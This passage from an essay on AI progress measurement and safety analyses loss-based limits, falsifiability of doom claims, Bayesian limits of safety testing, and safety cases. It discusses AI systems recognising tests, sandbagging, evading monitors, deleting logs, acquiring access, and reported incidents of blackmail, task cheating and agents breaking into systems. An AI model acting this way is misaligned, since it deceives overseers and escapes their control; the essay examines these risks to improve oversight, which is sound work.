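Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others, and wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. In an earlier proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic suggested reporting how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses.

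These measures are closer than loss to what people fear, since a model that can evade its monitors is dangerous whether its loss is 0.69 or 0.90. They are also harder to calculate, and developers who used several would have to decide whether to stop when any one crosses its limit or only when all of them do. Stopping at the first is more cautious and doesn't require anyone to weigh one danger against another, but a single faulty measure could halt development.

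A measure of "overall capability" also depends on how different skills are weighted. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A limit of 165 on the overall index would stop only Astra, while the same limit on the software score would stop only Fable. A group worried about runaway progress might reasonably choose the software score, since skill at software probably does more to speed up AI research.

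### What would connect a loss to people?

We can put people on the scale by having them predict tokens too. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did this and found that people were worse at it than even fairly small language models. By this standard machines surpassed us years ago, when they were still very bad at most human work. The comparison is determinate, but it isn't the one Altman and Brockman want.

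Another approach starts from the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, called the floor. The floor is above zero because people's writing is partly unpredictable. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a proposal by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that uses the gap between a model's loss and this floor to estimate how long the model could pass as human.

An ideal judge knows how likely each token would be if a person were writing and how likely it would be if the model were. The judge starts at even odds. When a person is writing, each token adds, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the gap. The judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 that a person is writing when the evidence adds up to ln 100, or about 4.6. This takes about 51 tokens with a gap of 0.09 and about 460 with a gap of 0.01. The smaller the gap, the longer the model can imitate a person before the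 judge can be confident.

To use this method, we need to know the floor. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with his proposal. If OpenAI's code has a floor of 0.60, a model with a loss of 0.69 has a gap of 0.09, and its output can be distinguished from OpenAI's code within a few lines. If the floor is 0.68, the same model has a gap of 0.01, and distinguishing its output takes nine times as many lines.

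The method also measures resemblance, so it has the same flaw as Alan Turing's imitation game. A model that reached the floor would write exactly as people do, mistakes included, and the calculation wouldn't show whether it could do better. A model also doesn't need to resemble people closely to be useful. Liu estimated, on the scaling laws of the time, that a language model able to produce humanlike science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems. It had used reinforcement learning to train its models to find proofs, which doesn't require fooling an ideal judge about who wrote them.

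The remaining approach is to look at what models with various losses have done. This is how the loss of 0.76 came to be associated with open mathematical problems. But these associations come after the fact, and models with a loss of about 0.90 have had capability scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki extrapolates to a loss of 0.68–0.70 and predicts that something important will happen there, without predicting what.

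Average loss is a poor measure of particular abilities. Suppose that ten of 10,000 tokens of code reflect a clever idea by the programmer, and a new model raises their probabilities from 1% to 90%. This lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. If the model had instead learned the company's formatting habits and raised the probability of every token by a hundredth of its previous value, the loss would have fallen by about 0.01, roughly twice as much.

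A capability index wouldn't define the limit relative to human ability either. Epoch anchors its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so no score means "as good as the best human". Researchers could have experts take the same benchmarks and mark their scores on the scale, but they would still have to show that the benchmarks measure the same thing in people and machines.

Nobody has yet found a link between a model's loss and claims about exceeding humans that would support Altman and Brockman's limit. Pachocki's limit doesn't need such a link. Auditors could check a rule such as "No developer may train a model with a loss below 0.70 on this text" once everyone had agreed on the text, the tokens and what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about where the limit falls, because they think AI progress should slow down now regardless. Anyone who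 wants the limit to mark a certain distance beyond human ability has to measure that distance directly, by giving experts and models the same work and comparing the results for each kind of work.

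## How can forecasts and safety claims about superintelligence be made able to fail?

Auditors could show that a developer had broken an agreed limit on pretraining loss. It is harder to say what evidence would disprove a prediction of catastrophe or a claim that a system is safe. Some critics think nothing could refute warnings about superintelligence, because the warnings are consistent with anything machines do.

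### The charge that warnings fit any evidence

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared Nick Bostrom with skeptical theists, a group of philosophers who defend belief in God. Their opponents point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer that burns to death in a forest fire with nobody around. They argue that such suffering probably has no purpose, and that a good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Skeptical theists answer that people know too little to draw this conclusion, since God could have reasons beyond our understanding.

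Danaher found the same reasoning in Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom argued that an obvious precaution, keeping a new AI in a sealed environment until it has behaved well in many tests, could fail. An unfriendly AI might realize people were testing it and behave well until they could no longer stop it, which he called a "treacherous turn". It might even fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. Like the skeptical theists, Bostrom argues that when a mind is far greater than ours, we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

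If AIs can hide what they can do, one might be hiding it already. In 2015, Danaher gave Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as examples. He thought this consequence of Bostrom's idea was either absurd, in which case Bostrom should revise the idea, or a reason to stop all AI development at once, but he didn't say which.

Danaher likened the idea to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, to show why it might be absurd. But a machine with its own goals could have a reason to behave differently when people watch it, which nobody has reason to think is true of the sun. The suspicion has also become less outlandish. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the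 company's results.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge more forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and write that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have goals alien to ours, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

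Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of training that also makes predictions about existing AIs, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use these AIs every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers repeatedly trained chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that people could explain away any kindness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

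Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. They say a theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that people blackmail, cheat and hate too, so the incidents fit a theory of human drives better.

### The replies

Yudkowsky had already answered the demand for a track record in a 2024 essay about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The scheme's spokesman boasts that it has paid everyone so far and dismisses doubts as mere theory. But an honest fund would have paid everyone too, so investors can't tell from the payments which kind of fund it is. Someone who works out where the money comes from can know that the scheme will collapse, though not when. A reader commenting on a repost of Barnett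 and colleagues' essay likewise objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers get only one try. Engineers can correct mistakes while an AI is too weak to resist, but everything has to work already when it becomes strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between, with AIs that, like Microsoft, are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They think people will learn from these AIs.

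Both sides of that disagreement could find support in events this year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in the spring and began breaking into other companies' systems in July. Barnett and colleagues could point out that people discovered a problem at an intermediate stage and can now work on it. Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that the agents had coordinated to acquire resources, and that OpenAI first acknowledged the problem at the end of July. For such events to test the two views, both sides would have to commit to predictions beforehand, such as whether the number of break-ins per million tasks will rise or fall as models become more capable.

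### Claims that can't fail and claims nobody can test yet

Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse if a 100-ton train crosses it. The cars that cross safely every day don't test her claim, but such a train would. If she had said only that the bridge will collapse under any load too heavy for it, no crossing could prove her wrong.

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is like the claim about the train. It is false if someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's and people are still alive decades later. People could refute the claim this way but could never confirm it, because they would all be dead if it came true.

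But the claim's defenders could make it unable to fail by waiting until afterward to say what it meant. If people built a machine and survived, the defenders could say that it wasn't really superintelligent, or that it was still waiting to act. To rule this out, they have to say now which abilities would make a machine superintelligent and how long people would have to survive after building one for the claim to be false.

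Barnett and colleagues are right that a claim nobody can test yet needs other support. The engineer can offer her calculations and tests on the same kind of steel. If Yudkowsky and Soares have nothing comparable, their confidence is unjustified, but their claim is still falsifiable because it could turn out to be false. The rival prediction, that developers will keep superintelligent AI safe by fixing problems as they arise, also can't be tested until such an AI exists.

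### When good behavior is evidence of safety

A calculation with Bayes' rule shows what testers can learn from good behavior. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe. They put it through 100 scenarios, and it behaves well in all of them. A safe system would certainly do this, so the probability that the system is unsafe is now:

P(unsafe | passes) = 0.1 × p / (0.1 × p + 0.9)

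Here p is the chance that an unsafe system would pass all 100 tests, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

| What an unsafe system would do | p | Probability of being unsafe after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehave in 2% of scenarios, at random | 13% | 1.5% |
| Recognize every test and behave well | 100% | 10% |
| Testers think there is a 30% chance that it would recognize every test, and otherwise it misbehaves in 2% | 39% | 4.2% |

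If an unsafe system would misbehave at random, passing a safety test is strong evidence of safety, and further tests can make the remaining doubt as small as anyone likes. But an unsafe system that recognizes every test could behave well each time, so passing would be no evidence of safety. When the testers are unsure which kind of system they would be facing, more tests of the same sort can't bring the probability that it is unsafe below about 3.2%. To lower it further, they need evidence that an unsafe system couldn't easily fake, such as the result of a test it can't distinguish from ordinary work.

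Ordinary use can provide some of this evidence. METR wrote in its March review that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence that the model doesn't misbehave carelessly, but only very weak evidence that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity.

A poisoner would bring cookies too, so a coworker's cookies are no evidence of goodwill. People eat them because they know from long experience that poisoners are extremely rare among coworkers. Nobody has such experience of superintelligent machines, so the argument depends on the 10% the testers started with and on how likely an unsafe system is to pass.

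Bayes' rule also limits what either side can claim about misbehavior. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AIs have alien drives, and expects a serious incident within a year with probability 90% if they do and 60% if they don't. An incident should raise her probability of alien drives to 60%, and a year without one should lower it to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't count incidents as evidence for their theory and treat a quiet year as no evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues likewise can't count quiet years in their favor and ignore incidents, unless human drives would make those incidents at least as likely as alien drives would.

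### What a forecast has to specify

Forecasting sites make predictions checkable by fixing their content in advance. A good question has a deadline and resolution criteria, which describe the event that would settle it. It also names someone to decide whether the event has happened and explains how to handle unforeseen cases.

Most forecasters give probabilities, so a single result rarely proves them wrong. Scoring rules instead measure their accuracy over many forecasts. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 90% to an event gets a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who is often confident and wrong ends up with a bad score. But judging forecasters this way requires many settled questions, and Sarma and colleagues report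 that AGI forecasting lacks them.

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked since 2020 when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to meet four criteria:

- It reliably passes the kind of Turing test that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
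- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

These criteria are much more exact than any definition of AGI in a company charter, but they still became less useful over time. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, above the roughly 600 that the criterion required. But OpenAI didn't publish its training data, which very probably included more than the limit of ten SAT exams. The limit was a sensible precaution against cramming, but it can disqualify a model trained on much of the internet even if the model is very good at mathematics.

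The Loebner contest was last held in 2019. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Whether that meets the criterion depends on whether the experiment was the right kind of test, and there is no longer a contest to settle this. Metaculus can declare a question ambiguous or annul it, which is fair to the forecasters but leaves them without a result. A better rule would specify how to choose a replacement if a test disappears.

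Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on criteria like Metaculus's have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. Forecasters can disagree widely even when they use the same definition. In surveys, reframing the question can move answers by 10 to 15 years, and people in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Better definitions won't remove disagreements over how to interpret the same data, but they make it possible to find out who was right.

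### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the first of a series of milestones was a "superhuman coder". A company has one if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This definition specifies which humans the AI is compared with, on what work, by what margin and with how much computing power. However, only the company knows its own computing power and how fast its engineers work, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had reached the milestone.

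The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, so that prediction can't have failed yet. Early in 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario implied. By then it had replaced the superhuman coder milestone with an "automated coder", which could take over all of a company's coding. The new milestone is easier to understand but no longer specifies 30 times the speed, so forecasts of the two aren't quite comparable.

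The project also defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. This replaces "greatly exceeds" with a margin, which we can calculate for chess. If the median professional is rated 2500 and the champion 2800, the gap is 300 points, so the AI needs a rating of 3400. The Elo formula predicts that it would score about 97 points in 100 games against the champion. For management or diplomacy, someone would first have to invent a scale on which such gaps can be compared, and "virtually all" remains vague.

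Forecasts of automated coding often rely on METR's *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. To calculate these horizons, METR treated the average time of people's successful attempts as exact and ignored failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum user reanalyzed the figures and found that such choices change the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human times are off by as much as people typically differ from each other.

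This affects forecasts of when a model will reach a horizon of, say, one month. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress, so two honest judges using different methods could give dates months apart for the same milestone. The forecaster can prevent this by stating which version of the analysis counts.

Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and found that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A forecast tied to a test with an upper limit needs a rule for what happens when models reach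 that limit. Otherwise, people will argue about whether the models have reached the milestone or only the limit of what the test can measure.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries open their safety claims to challenge by writing a *safety case*, a document that contains a claim, evidence, an argument connecting the two, and conditions that would defeat the argument. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

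For a railway bridge, the claim might be that it can carry 100-ton trains for 50 years. The argument is that a bridge will stand if every girder can bear three times the expected load, and the evidence comes from tests on the girders. The conditions of defeat could include rust deeper than two millimeters. If an inspector finds deeper rust, the safety case fails even if the bridge is still standing. The main advantage of writing the conditions down is that engineers can then act before anyone gets hurt.

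AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments about misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". This meant that there was no "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Two people could agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether it refuted this claim, because they could interpret "significant" and "significantly" differently.

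Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lays out its case about misalignment more explicitly, in eight main claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

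Anthropic also lists ways in which it could be wrong. For example, its models might recognize tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from tests of current models and from experience with earlier ones, to the extent that this experience came from tests. Several lines of evidence provide less support than their number suggests if one mistake could undermine them all. To make such a limitation a condition under which its case fails, a company has to add a figure, such as models recognizing more than 20% of tests.

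### METR's October review

In October METR published a review of this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They said the report was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

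Someone can consistently agree with a conclusion while doubting the methods behind it. Suppose that before reading the report she thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would yield a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, that verdict reduces her estimate only to about 16%, so most of her confidence that the risk is low still comes from what she knew before.

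The reason Jurkovic and colleagues gave for agreeing may also not last. Limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives, and in June METR's own tasks had already failed to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. METR judged from those tests and other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may well be right, but it is less secure than one based on a test the model clearly failed.

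Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

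### Rewriting "this superintelligent system is safe"

A developer can make this claim checkable by rewriting it until two strangers would agree on whether it had failed. Each change makes the claim clearer but leaves something out.

| Change | The claim now | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Name the system | "Model M, version 4, with the tools on this list, is safe." | Other superintelligent systems, and M after an update |
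| Name the harm | "M will not kill anyone, or do more than $10 million of damage, through actions that nobody authorized." | Deliberate misuse, lost jobs and a gradual loss of control |
| Name the place and time | "This holds while Company C uses M to run its warehouses in 2027." | Stolen copies, other customers and everything after 2027 |
| Add warning signs | "M will also make no more than three unauthorized attempts per million tasks to gain access, copy itself or disable monitoring." | Dangers that give no warning |
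| Name a judge | "Three named engineers will decide from the complete logs, and a gap in the logs counts as a failure." | Anything M does that the logs don't record |

The developer removes the word "superintelligent" in the first step, but M's abilities still matter in the later steps. A list of harms written for a system that can only move boxes would be too short for one that can also design viruses. The developer should record which kinds of work M does better than experts and explain how the list of harms reflects those abilities.

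The warning signs are meant to reveal that a safety claim is false before anyone dies. If M killed everyone, nobody would be left to judge the claim. But the warning signs depend on the assumption that a dangerous system would first make smaller attempts that people could catch. A system that waited might make none, so the developer has to defend this assumption separately.

The developer can collect evidence before 2027 by giving M a million trial tasks. If M made unauthorized attempts at a rate of three per million, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would be good evidence that the rate is lower, provided the trials resemble warehouse work and M can't tell them from real tasks.

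We can check the wording by trying cases on the two strangers. Suppose M deletes old logs to free up disk space. One stranger thinks it disabled monitoring and the other thinks it was tidying up, but they don't have to settle this, because a gap in the logs counts as a failure. Now suppose M uses accurate arguments to persuade a manager to give it wider access. The strangers may disagree about whether that access was authorized. The developer could settle this by adding that a manager's permission counts unless M said something false to get it. But the claim would then permit M to gain control of the warehouses through honest persuasion, which some people fear as much as a break-in.

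When METR assessed the acceleration of Anthropic's research, it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on evidence Anthropic had redacted. The engineers who judge M would need at least that right, because otherwise two strangers reading their verdict couldn't tell whether it rested on redacted evidence.

If M makes ten unauthorized attempts in its first million tasks, the strangers will agree that the developer's claim about M was false. They may still disagree about whether superintelligent systems in general can be safe. To reassure people about that, a developer has to argue from how M behaves in a warehouse to how other machines will behave elsewhere, and critics can challenge that argument wherever the rewritten claim left something out.
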